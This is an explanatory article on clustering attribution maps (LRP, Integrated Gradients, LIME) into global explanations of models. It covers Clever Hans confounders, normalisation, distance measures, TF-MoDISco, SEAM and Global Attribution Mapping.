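# Clustering attribution maps into global explanations of a model

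## Why single heatmaps do not explain a whole model

Clustering attribution maps is a technique in explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. An *attribution map* gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. For a loan application, the features might be income, age and existing debt. For a photograph, they are usually pixels, and people draw the scores as a coloured overlay, so the map is also called a *heatmap*. The technique groups similar maps from many inputs and uses the few resulting groups to summarise how the model reaches its predictions.

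One map is a *local explanation*, an account of a single prediction. A *global explanation* is an account of the model's behaviour over many inputs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the clustering of attribution maps as a combination of the two: the raw material is local and the result is global. The hope is that each cluster corresponds to a *prediction strategy*, meaning a recurring pattern of evidence that carries a group of predictions. An image classifier might recognise some ships by their sails and others by the wheelhouse, for instance. (That is a fairly modest notion of strategy. Two recurring patterns in the heatmaps need not be two separate mechanisms inside the network.)

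### Where the scores come from

Any clustering of maps inherits the quirks of whatever method produced them. Three methods matter most here, and they define "contribution" differently.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the model's output score and passes that score backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In the basic rule, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ hands each neuron $i$ below it the share

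$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight connecting the two. Say $R_k$ is 0.6 and two neurons feed $k$ with contributions of 4 and −1. They receive 0.8 and −0.2, which again add up to 0.6. Each layer conserves the total in this way, so the pixel scores sum to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. A positive score is evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it. Conservation is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, though. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that obeys it perfectly and gives every input feature the same sign as the prediction, which for most problems is an absurd account of the evidence.

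Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, measures contributions against a *baseline input* $x'$, a neutral reference such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradient of the output $F$ along the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

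The gradient at $x$ can be zero even when a feature contributed to the output. Consider a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map would give the feature no credit. The average slope along the path from 0 to 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. Scores computed this way always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. But *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths between the same two points also have this property, so completeness does not determine the individual scores. The scores also depend on the baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ forces a score of zero on any pixel that equals its baseline value, so a black pixel can never earn credit against a black baseline, however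 much the model depends on it.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and switch random subsets of them off. They run the model on each altered copy $z$ and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

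$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2,$$

where $z'$ records which parts are still on, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of $g$, usually limited to some small number of features, are the scores. Nothing forces them to sum to the output. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same input can differ. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, add a more basic complaint. They study a model that uses features 1 and 2 when a sixth feature is negative and features 3 and 4 when it is positive, and show that LIME struggles to pick out which pair is in use for a given input. That is awkward for anyone who wants to cluster the maps, since the difference between those two cases is exactly what the clusters ought to recover.

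### What an average loses

Averaging is the obvious way to combine many maps into one global account, but it can hide differences between predictions. Suppose a model has two input features, and half of its predictions have the map (0.9, 0.1) while the other half have (0.1, 0.9). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), which describes a model that relies equally on both features for every prediction, and this model never does. A second model that produced (0.5, 0.5) on every input would have the same mean, so the average cannot distinguish the two models.

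Averaging signed scores can hide an effect completely, because positive and negative values cancel. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where an outcome falls by 5 for each unit of a feature $X_2$ when a third feature is negative, and rises by 5 when the third feature is positive. Both cases are equally common, so the average effect of $X_2$ is zero, and a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the most influential feature in the data does nothing. Gkolemis and colleagues call this *aggregation bias*. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by splitting the inputs into regions before summarising them. In its example, the model contains the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is either 1 or −1, and the separate effect of $X_1$ averages to zero over the whole dataset. After the split, that effect is $3x_1$ in the region where $X_2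 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ in the region where $X_2 = -1$.

Taking absolute values first would stop the cancelling, but it would not rescue the (0.5, 0.5) example, where nothing was negative to begin with.

A further problem with images is that the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, averaged the heatmaps of a network's ship predictions. Individual maps highlighted a bow, sails or a wheelhouse, but the average highlighted the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put ships.

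In a linear model, each feature's weight is the same for every input, so the weight vector is the global explanation. In a nonlinear model, the features that matter can change from one input to the next, so one set of scores may not be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that a feature can be important globally but irrelevant to a particular prediction, or the reverse.

### Clever Hans behaviour

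Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. In machine learning, *Clever Hans behaviour* means correct predictions that rely on a *confounder*, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is irrelevant to the task.

High test accuracy does little to rule out reliance on an accidental correlation. Researchers usually split one collection into training, validation and test sets, so, as Delzer and Bender point out, the correlation is present in all three and using it also raises the test score. Accuracy drops later, when the model is applied to data from another source. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. The LIME explanation of one prediction gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers.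 "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier scored 57.3%, not far above chance. Retraining it without many such words lowered its accuracy on the original test to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have selected the version that did worse on new data.

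A single explanation can expose a confounder, and a few heatmaps are sometimes enough to explain a model. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the set-up made the problem easy to spot, since ten pictures were enough when snow or its absence settled every prediction.

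Most confounders appear in only some inputs. If 22% of texts contain a confounding word, a person who reads six random explanations has about a 23% chance of never seeing it ($0.78^6$). If 1% of inputs contain the confounder, a person must view 299 random maps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected case. They may still not recognise the problem, because a single odd map among hundreds looks like a quirk of the method or of that image. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes of an image dataset and missed that their network recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the pictures. They found this only after clustering the maps.

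All of these are classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the problem also affects *foundation models*, the large models, trained mostly without task labels, that developers adapt to build many current systems. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) found Clever Hans effects to be widespread in popular image models trained without labels. One of the models examined was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, a general model that links images with text. According to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, PubMedCLIP usually places two similar lung X-rays close together, but it does so largely because the images share text annotations, and it makes little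 use of the lungs themselves.

PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on the confounder from CLIP. This is more serious than a flaw in a single classifier because a confounder in a foundation model passes to every diagnostic tool that developers build on it, and common benchmarks do not reveal it. Kauffmann and colleagues also report significant losses of performance in the downstream models when the data shift in plausible ways or the mix of subgroups changes. To see what the models were matching, they used a variant of LRP that scores pairs of pixels, one from each image, because the similarity between two images depends on both.

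The study also covered anomaly detectors, which flag unusual items, for instance on a production line. Their scores depended heavily on fine image detail irrelevant to the task, so cleaner images could make a detector classify everything as normal. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported this kind of problem. It compared heatmaps with pixel-by-pixel annotations of real defects, and every model it tested showed the effect in at least some cases, though in different ways.

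### Choosing which explanations to read

If nobody can read every map and a random handful may miss the important ones, one option is to choose the handful well. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this along with LIME, under the name SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"). The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The procedure puts all the LIME scores in a table $W$ with one row per input and one column per feature, and gives each feature $j$ a global importance

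$$I_j = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |W_{ij}|},$$

so that features which help explain many inputs count for more. A set of chosen explanations *covers* a feature if at least one of them gives it a score other than zero, and the value of the set is the total importance of the features it covers. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable, so SP-LIME builds it greedily, each time adding the explanation that brings in the most importance not yet covered. This is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. It also helped in practice. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to say which of two newsgroup classifiers would do better in the real world, those who saw SP-LIME's selection chose correctly more often than those who saw a random one.

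In the two-feature example, suppose the first instance SP-LIME picks has the map (0.9, 0.1). Both scores are above zero, so this pick covers both features, and a second pick can't add anything. SP-LIME's selection criterion then doesn't favor showing the user a map from the other half of the data, because it counts which features appear, and the two halves differ in how much each feature matters. SP-LIME can also miss rare confounders. Because of the square root in its importance score, a word that matters in one text out of a hundred gets a tenth of the importance of a word that matters equally strongly in all of them, and a small budget may run out before SP-LIME picks a text with the rare word.

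Even a good selection of maps doesn't show how many inputs each map represents, or which ones. If LIME had dropped the small scores, SP-LIME would have returned one map from each half, but the user could not have told whether each map stood for 50% of the inputs or whether one stood for 99% and the other for 1%. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie et al., 2019) identified this gap when it proposed Global Attribution Mapping, an early method for clustering attributions. A problem that affects 1% of inputs calls for a very different response from one that affects 50%, and to repair either one an engineer has to know which inputs are affected.

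Some recent work still selects a fixed number of cases but also groups what their explanations show. *L2GTX* (2026), a method for time series, selects $B$ representative cases and then merges the events in their explanations, such as peaks and rises, into clusters with a typical time and size. The more direct fix is to assign *every* input to the explanation it most resembles and count the inputs assigned to each. This requires a measure of resemblance between maps, and assigning every input by such a measure is already a form of clustering.

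Methods for clustering attribution maps mostly follow the same sequence. The analyst computes a map for every input of interest, using the same attribution method and settings, and normalises the maps so that differences in overall scale or image size do not hide differences in pattern. The analyst then measures the dissimilarity between each pair of maps and records the results in a table called a *distance matrix*, which a clustering algorithm uses to group the maps. Someone compares typical members of each group with the original inputs and guesses what the model is using. Finally, the analyst tests the guess by changing the suspected feature and running the model again. For example, when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut a source tag out of horse photographs, the classifier's "horse" score fell.

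## Normalising attribution maps and measuring how alike they are

The choice of normalisation and distance measure determines much of what a clustering algorithm can find. Normalisation removes some differences between maps, and the distance measure ignores or gives little weight to others. If two maps end up at distance zero, no clustering algorithm will separate them. It is therefore useful to check which pairs of maps each choice makes identical.

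### What normalisation throws away

Raw maps differ in overall size. An LRP map sums to the output score, so a prediction with a score of 8 might have the map (6, 2, 0) and a weaker one the map (0.6, 0.2, 0). Dividing every score by the map's total absolute value,

$$\hat a_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j |a_j|},$$

turns both into (0.75, 0.25, 0). The proportions and the signs survive, and the strength of the evidence is gone. The absolute values in the denominator matter. The map (5, −4.9) sums to only 0.1, so dividing by the plain sum would inflate it to (50, −49).

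This scaling also gives weak maps the same weight as strong ones. A map of (0.002, 0.001) becomes roughly (0.67, 0.33), and if those scores were numerical noise, the noise now counts as much as any real pattern. Filtering out such maps first is safer.

The main alternative is scaling to *unit length*, which divides by $\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}$ instead of the total. Both methods remove differences in overall size, but they can lead to different results when maps are compared by Euclidean distance. For example, if two maps each spread their relevance evenly over 100 pixels, with no pixel in common, dividing by the total makes every score 0.01 and puts the maps about 0.14 apart. Two maps that each put all their relevance on a single, different pixel are 1.41 apart. The first pair is ten times closer only because its relevance is more spread out, so clustering may group maps that are diffuse rather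 than maps that highlight the same pixels. With unit length, both pairs are 1.41 apart.

The analyst must also decide whether to keep the signs of the scores. Suppose a loan model gives income a score of 0.6 and age a score of −0.4 for one applicant, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another. Age counted against approval for the first applicant and in favour of it for the second. Taking absolute values turns both maps into (0.6, 0.4), so they no longer distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Keeping only the positive scores also loses information, since (0.6, −0.4) then becomes the same map as (0.6, 0). Sometimes the attribution method has already removed the negative evidence. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions, so its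 heatmaps contained no negative scores.

*Pooling* shrinks a map by replacing each block of pixels with one number, usually the sum or the mean. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the padding problem, works on heatmaps pooled to 20 by 20 cells. Pooling keeps rough location and discards fine detail, which makes the comparison faster and less sensitive to small shifts, except when a shift crosses a cell boundary. If pixels 1 to 5 form one cell and pixels 6 to 10 the next, moving relevance from pixel 1 to pixel 5 leaves the pooled map unchanged, but moving it from pixel 5 to pixel 6 puts it in a different cell.

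Pooling can also cancel out scores of opposite sign. A cell with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 sums to zero, just like an empty cell. Taking absolute values first would keep the effect visible but lose its direction. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* describes the same problem for a model that outputs a series of values along the genome. Gradient methods need a single number to explain, and combining the outputs either cancels opposite effects or loses their direction. The study avoided the problem by altering the inputs and comparing the full outputs.

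### When alignment removes the evidence

Medical images allow a stronger kind of normalisation. Software can warp scans of brains with different sizes and shapes onto a common template, so that a given position corresponds to the same anatomy in everyone. Tinauer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish patients with probable Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, using 226 scans from each group. They then computed heatmaps, warped them to a standard brain, reduced both the original and the warped versions to a resolution of 2 mm, and clustered each set.

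For one network, trained with an extra penalty for relevance outside the brain, only the warped heatmaps formed groups that matched the diagnoses. One group came entirely from patients, and its heatmaps showed more relevance in the right basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain where iron builds up in the disease). Another group came mostly from controls.

The researchers gave a second network scans with everything but the brain removed. Its unwarped heatmaps fell into groups that seemed to reflect the brain's outline and volume, but these groups merged after warping. Tinauer and colleagues warn that this kind of processing may hide features that depend on position. The warning deserves some weight because the two networks were about equally accurate (77.0% and 75.9%). If a network relies on the shape of the brain mask, warping every brain to the same shape removes what an auditor would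 want to see. Clustering both warped and unwarped heatmaps, as they did, therefore seems sensible.

### Four ways to measure distance

*Euclidean distance* compares two maps position by position:

$$d_E(a,b) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}.$$

Any difference between two maps makes this distance greater than zero. But it squares the differences, so a few large scores can outweigh many small ones.

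*Cosine distance* looks only at the direction in which a map points:

$$d_C(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The cosine distance $d_C$ is 0 for maps that differ only by a positive factor, 1 for maps with no feature in common and 2 for exact opposites. The loan maps (0.6, −0.4) and (0.6, 0.4), which differ only in the sign of the second value, are about 0.62 apart. For maps scaled to unit length, the Euclidean distance $d_E$ satisfies $d_E^2 = 2d_C$. Both measures then rank all pairs in the same order, so an analyst gains little by switching between them.

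Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each map's mean. Some clustering methods use its absolute value. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) groups the internal units of a network by the distance $1 - |\rho|$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two units' scores, so two units with perfectly negatively correlated scores have distance zero. This makes sense for finding redundant units, because either one predicts the other. For attribution maps, it would put a map and the same map with every sign flipped in the same cluster.

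*Top-k overlap* reduces each map to the set $T_k$ of its $k$ highest-scoring features and counts how many the two sets share:

$$d_k(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 2$, the maps (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) are identical, because features 1 and 2 lead in both. The measure ignores the sizes of the scores, their order within the top $k$ and everything below it. This is attractive when the exact scores are unreliable and a reader would look only at the top few anyway. It is touchy at the cut-off, however, since scores of 0.301 and 0.299 can swap places and change the set. (Rank distances, which Global Attribution Mapping uses, compare the order of all the features.)

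*Wasserstein distance* treats each map as a pile of relevance and asks for the least work needed to move one pile onto the other. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the amount moved from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\delta(i,j)$ for the distance between the two positions. Then

$$W(a,b) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\delta(i,j), \qquad \sum_j \pi_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} = b_j.$$

The two conditions require that all the attribution in the first map is moved to form the second, so both maps must have the same total. Dividing each map by its total absolute value guarantees this only if no scores are negative. An analyst with signed maps has to take absolute values or treat the positive and negative parts separately.

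### The shifted pattern, and its reverse

Suppose three maps over a row of ten pixels each have all their relevance on a single pixel: pixel 1 in the first map, pixel 2 in the second and pixel 10 in the third. A person would call the first two nearly the same. Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{2}$ for every pair, because one score falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. Cosine distance and top-1 overlap distance are both 1 for every pair. Wasserstein distance is 1 between the first and second maps, 8 between the second and third, and 9 between the first and third.

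Some clustering methods convert distances into similarities before grouping the maps. For example, Delzer and Bender describe a version of SpRAy that uses a Gaussian kernel, which has the general form $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$. The kernel can't recover information that the distance leaves out, so three equal distances become three equal similarities, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

Wasserstein distance is sensitive to stray relevance. Moving a tenth of the total relevance across 100 pixels takes as much work as moving the whole pattern by 10 pixels, so a speckled background can affect the distance as much as the object does. The distance also takes a lot of computation. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the table of possible moves $\pi$ has about 2.5 billion entries for each pair of maps, and a thousand maps make 499,500 pairs. Pooling is therefore almost necessary, and reducing each map to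 a grid of 20 by 20 cells shrinks the table to 160,000 entries.

Wasserstein distance still depends on position. It grows with the length of a shift, so the map of a bird in the left corner remains far from the map of the same bird in the right corner.

Conversely, two maps can be identical even when the model relies on different features. For example, the bottom left corner might contain a watermark in one photograph and a horse's hoof in another. If the model relies on that corner in both, with the same scores, the distance between the maps is zero under any measure that compares only where the relevance lies, including all those above. A cluster of such maps would mix a confounder with a legitimate feature. To separate them, the analyst needs information that the heatmap lacks, such as the image content under the highlighted pixels or the relevance of channels inside the network.

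This problem is smaller for tabular data, because each column holds the same feature, such as income, in every row. But two rows can have the same attribution score for income even if one income is very high and the other is middling.

### An attempt to cluster by shape

The first version of the paper by Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which dates from 2019, took on the shifting problem for photographs. Its argument against Euclidean distance was the one above: the measure matches relevance only at the same position, while an object can turn up anywhere in a picture. It considered Wasserstein distance and also a variant called *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which drops absolute position altogether. In its usual squared form, the variant minimises

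$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} \big( \delta(i,k) - \delta(j,l) \big)^2\, \pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}.$$

Here $i$ and $k$ are two positions in the first map, and $j$ and $l$ are the positions in the second map that receive their relevance. The sum is small if moving the relevance roughly preserves the distances between points. The pattern's position has no effect. For example, suppose one map divides its relevance equally between pixels 1 and 4, and another between pixels 7 and 10. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is 6, but the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is 0 because the two spots are three pixels apart in both maps. Rotating or mirroring a pattern also preserves the distances within it, so neither affects the Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

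The clusters did reflect shape, with snakes and owls among the examples. But Anders and colleagues found them harder to interpret than the clusters from Euclidean distance, and went back to that simpler measure.

This is a judgement about readability, and it doesn't show that the shape clusters were wrong about the model. Euclidean distance should also do well in a search for confounders, because it compares fixed positions. A source tag or a strip of padding tends to occupy the same place in every image that has it, while the legitimate objects move around. A confounder that also moves around, such as a particular toy that appears somewhere in many of the pictures, would be much easier to miss.

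### Aligning the pieces: TF-MoDISco

In genomics, patterns usually vary in position. Proteins called *transcription factors* switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns, or *motifs*, which can occur almost anywhere in a sequence. Researchers train networks on sequences of the letters A, C, G and T to predict, for example, where a protein binds, and then want to know which motifs the network has learned. According to *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing*, people can often interpret image attributions by eye, but attributions over DNA need a further step, motif discovery.

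The standard tool for that step is TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*. It cuts attribution maps into short, high-scoring segments called *seqlets* and compares these rather than whole maps, sliding them along one another to find the best fit. It then clusters them.

To find seqlets, the program adds up the scores in a window that moves along the sequence one letter at a time. It sets a threshold by comparing these sums with what noise would produce, which it estimates from shuffled DNA or from a curve fitted to the scores. If fewer than 3% or more than 20% of the windows pass, it adjusts the threshold. It then takes the highest-scoring window, adds some letters on either side, discards windows that overlap the result by more than half, and repeats. This selection reduces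 the weak-map problem described earlier because it removes most near-empty stretches of DNA before rescaling.

Next, the program divides each seqlet's scores by their total absolute value, keeping the signs. It compares two seqlets at every alignment in which they overlap by at least 70% and uses the best result. It also tries the *reverse complement* of one seqlet. DNA has two strands, with A opposite T and C opposite G, and the strands run in opposite directions, so GATA on one strand is TATC on the other. Both are the same binding site, but without this step the program would put them in different clusters.

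At first Shrikumar and colleagues measured similarity by correlation. They give a small example of what went wrong. Let

$$v_1 = (-1,-1,-2,4,-1,-1,-1),$$

and compare it with two altered copies. The copy $v_2$ keeps the 4 and has zeros everywhere else, while $v_3$ has a zero in place of the 4 and keeps all the other scores. So $v_1$ agrees with $v_2$ at one position and with $v_3$ at six. Yet its correlation is 0.98 with $v_2$ and only 0.87 with $v_3$, because correlation multiplies scores together and the single 4 dominates. Scores on individual seqlets are noisy, so one freak value could decide which cluster a seqlet joins. Their replacement, *continuous Jaccard similarity*, is

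$$J(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(a_i)\operatorname{sign}(b_i)\min(|a_i|,|b_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|a_i|,|b_i|)}.$$

It runs from −1 for opposites to 1 for identical vectors. In the example it gives 4/11 for $v_2$ and 7/11 for $v_3$, which reverses the order. Shrikumar and colleagues return to correlation when they merge finished motifs. Each motif is an average over many seqlets and so is less noisy, and they found that correlation worked better there. The better measure therefore depends on how noisy the maps are, even within one program.

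After computing the similarities, TF-MoDISco adjusts them for how crowded each region of the data is. It then groups the seqlets with a community-detection algorithm, which finds densely connected parts of a network, and averages the aligned seqlets in each group into a motif. The horse's hoof problem mostly goes away because a DNA map has four rows, one per letter, and so records which letter is at each position as well as how much it contributed. The program can also use "hypothetical" scores, which estimate what the absent letters would have contributed if present.

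The signs are useful in practice. *Multiple instance fine-mapping*, a study of a model that predicts which genetic variants affect gene regulation, ran TF-MoDISco on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative seqlets. Some positive and some negative patterns matched the motif of the same protein, ARID3A. The researchers then copied letters from the negative patterns into sequences with the positive ones, and vice versa, and reran the model to see what effect the differing letters had. Using absolute values could easily have merged the positive and negative patterns into a single cluster, hiding the contrast between them.

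Alignment loses the position of each motif, and therefore how several motifs are arranged on one sequence. By default, the program also breaks up any final cluster with fewer than 30 seqlets and reassigns the members that are similar enough to another cluster, so a rare pattern may be missing from the results.

### Current use in genomics

TF-MoDISco is still widely used, now at a much larger scale. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* sampled up to a million positive and a million negative seqlets per cell type, and kept 189 cell types with 945 models after quality control. The researchers still inspected the motifs by hand, and they excluded ten cell types whose models had learned mostly repetitive, uninformative patterns. *CREsted*, a software package for models of gene regulation, uses a faster version of TF-MoDISco to cluster seqlets within each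 cell type, then clusters the resulting patterns across cell types.

A motif that appears in one run may not reappear when researchers retrain the model on a different portion of the data. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* checked for this and dropped a motif for the protein Oct4, partly because the retrained models did not return it reliably. The step that cuts out seqlets is also open to question. *Tangermeme*, which presents another toolkit, planted one known motif in the middle of each of 100 random sequences. Both TF-MoDISco's procedure and Tangermeme's own marked extra segments, but TF-MoDISco's longer, fixed-length seqlets covered much more of the sequence. Some of the extra segments may be genuine, because random DNA contains partial matches by chance. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from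 personal genomes* clusters seqlets by a correlation-based similarity instead of the continuous Jaccard measure, and also allows for the reverse complement.

*Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, October 2025) introduced SEAM (Systematic Explanation of Attribution-based Mechanisms), which avoids the need for alignment by generating its inputs from a single DNA sequence. It typically makes 100,000 copies of the sequence, each with random mutations at about 10% of its positions, then computes an attribution map for every copy and clusters the whole maps. Because positions match across copies, SEAM can compare the maps using Euclidean distance. It then clusters them hierarchically, repeatedly merging the clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. With 100,000 maps there are about 5 billion pairs,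 and the software computes the distances in batches.

SEAM has its own normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the four letter scores at each position. Scores of (3, 1, 1, 1) become (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Every position holds exactly one letter, so subtracting the same amount from all four scores loses no information about which letter is better.

Seitz and colleagues identify what defines a cluster by measuring how much each position varies among its members. At a 10% mutation rate, a position with no role has an entropy (a measure of variability) of about 0.63 bits. A value near zero means every member kept the same letter, which suggests the pattern depends on it. A high value marks a position where mutations have destroyed a motif. In one fruit-fly sequence, a cluster shared a single mutation that turned an activating site into a repressor's site and sharply lowered the predicted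 activity. In another cluster, two mutations had moved the activating site by three letters, while the predicted activity stayed about the same. TF-MoDISco would align the moved site with the original and count them as one motif. SEAM separates them because a shift increases the Euclidean distance between their attribution maps, which is useful here because the shift is what sets the cluster apart.

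Seitz and colleagues also checked one case by changing the input. In a human gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where transcription starts, a pair of mutations created a new motif and reversed the predicted direction of transcription, while either mutation alone had little effect. They report that their findings held up under different numbers of clusters, clustering algorithms and attribution methods. However, all 100,000 maps come from close variants of a single sequence, so the clusters describe the model's behaviour near that sequence and reveal little about the rest of the genome. SEAM also inherits the assumption that contributions add up, so it can miss interactions.

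The choice of measure depends largely on whether a position means the same thing in every input and whether shifts in position should be ignored or treated as meaningful differences.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | None, but it counts short and long shifts of a small spot alike | Tables, aligned scans, variants of one DNA sequence, images with confounders in fixed places |
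| Cosine | Overall size of the scores | The same data, when output strength varies |
| Top-k overlap | Score sizes, order within the top k, all lower features | Many features, few of which matter |
| Wasserstein | None, but short shifts count for little | Images or time series with small shifts and little stray relevance |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | Shift, rotation, mirroring | Images in which shape matters more than place |
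| Continuous Jaccard at the best alignment | Position and DNA strand | Sequences with short patterns that move |

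## Rank distances and Global Attribution Mapping

With tabular data such as loan applications, an analyst may care mainly about how the features rank in importance to a prediction. Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) clusters attribution maps by a *rank distance*, which compares them by this ranking. Ibrahim and colleagues designed GAM for data in which each feature has a clear meaning of its own. It suits images and speech less well, because a single pixel or sound sample means very little.

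### The algorithm

GAM takes maps from any attribution method, drops the signs and scales each map to a total of 1, so that each feature has a share of the importance. It then ranks the features in each map, giving rank 1 to the largest share. For example, the map (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has ranks (1, 2, 3), and the map (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) has ranks (1, 3, 2).

The next step is to fill in the distance matrix. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two distances, and both combine the ranks with the shares. Write $a$ and $b$ for two normalised maps and $r_a(i)$ for the rank of feature $i$ in map $a$. The weighted *Kendall's tau distance* is

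$$d_\tau(a,b) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \, I\big\{ (r_a(i)-r_a(j))\,(r_b(i)-r_b(j)) < 0 \big\}, \qquad w_i = a_i b_i,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The condition holds when the two maps put features $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders. The plain Kendall distance just counts such pairs. The weighted version charges $w_i w_j$ for each one, so a swap between two trivial features costs almost nothing. The example maps disagree only about features 2 and 3, whose weights are 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The distance is therefore 0.0012.

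The alternative is the weighted *Spearman's rho squared*, which looks at how far each feature moves in the ranking:

$$d_\rho(a,b) = \sum_i a_i b_i \,\big(r_a(i) - r_b(i)\big)^2.$$

Features 2 and 3 each move by one place, so this distance is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

With $n$ features, the Kendall formula sums over $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which takes $O(n^2)$ time. The Spearman formula takes $O(n \log n)$ time, nearly all of it for sorting. With 1,000 features, that is 499,500 pairs against roughly 10,000 sorting steps. A merge sort that keeps running totals of the weights can add up Kendall's out-of-order pairs in $O(n \log n)$ time too. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend Spearman for large problems because it is faster and because it gives larger values, which makes differences more pronounced. The second reason is weak, since the clustering step only compares distances with one another, and multiplying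 them all by ten would not change the clusters. In Kendall's favour, they cite its better statistical behaviour as a measure of correlation. With either distance, the computer has to evaluate every pair of maps, and 2,000 maps make about two million pairs.

GAM then groups the maps with *K-medoids*. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, $K$, and the algorithm picks $K$ maps at random as the initial medoids. It assigns every map to its nearest medoid. Within each cluster, it adds up each member's distances to the other members, and the member with the smallest total becomes the new medoid. Suppose a cluster has three members, with a distance of 1 between the first and second, 2 between the second and third, and 3 between the first and third. Their totals are 4, 3 and 5, so the second member is the medoid. The algorithm repeats the assignment and the update until the medoids stop changing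 or it reaches a set number of rounds.

K-medoids represents each cluster by a medoid, which is the map of a real input that the analyst can look up. The better-known K-means algorithm uses an average, which may not match the map of any real input. K-medoids also needs only the distance matrix, so an analyst could replace the rank distance with a Euclidean or cosine distance without changing the rest of GAM.

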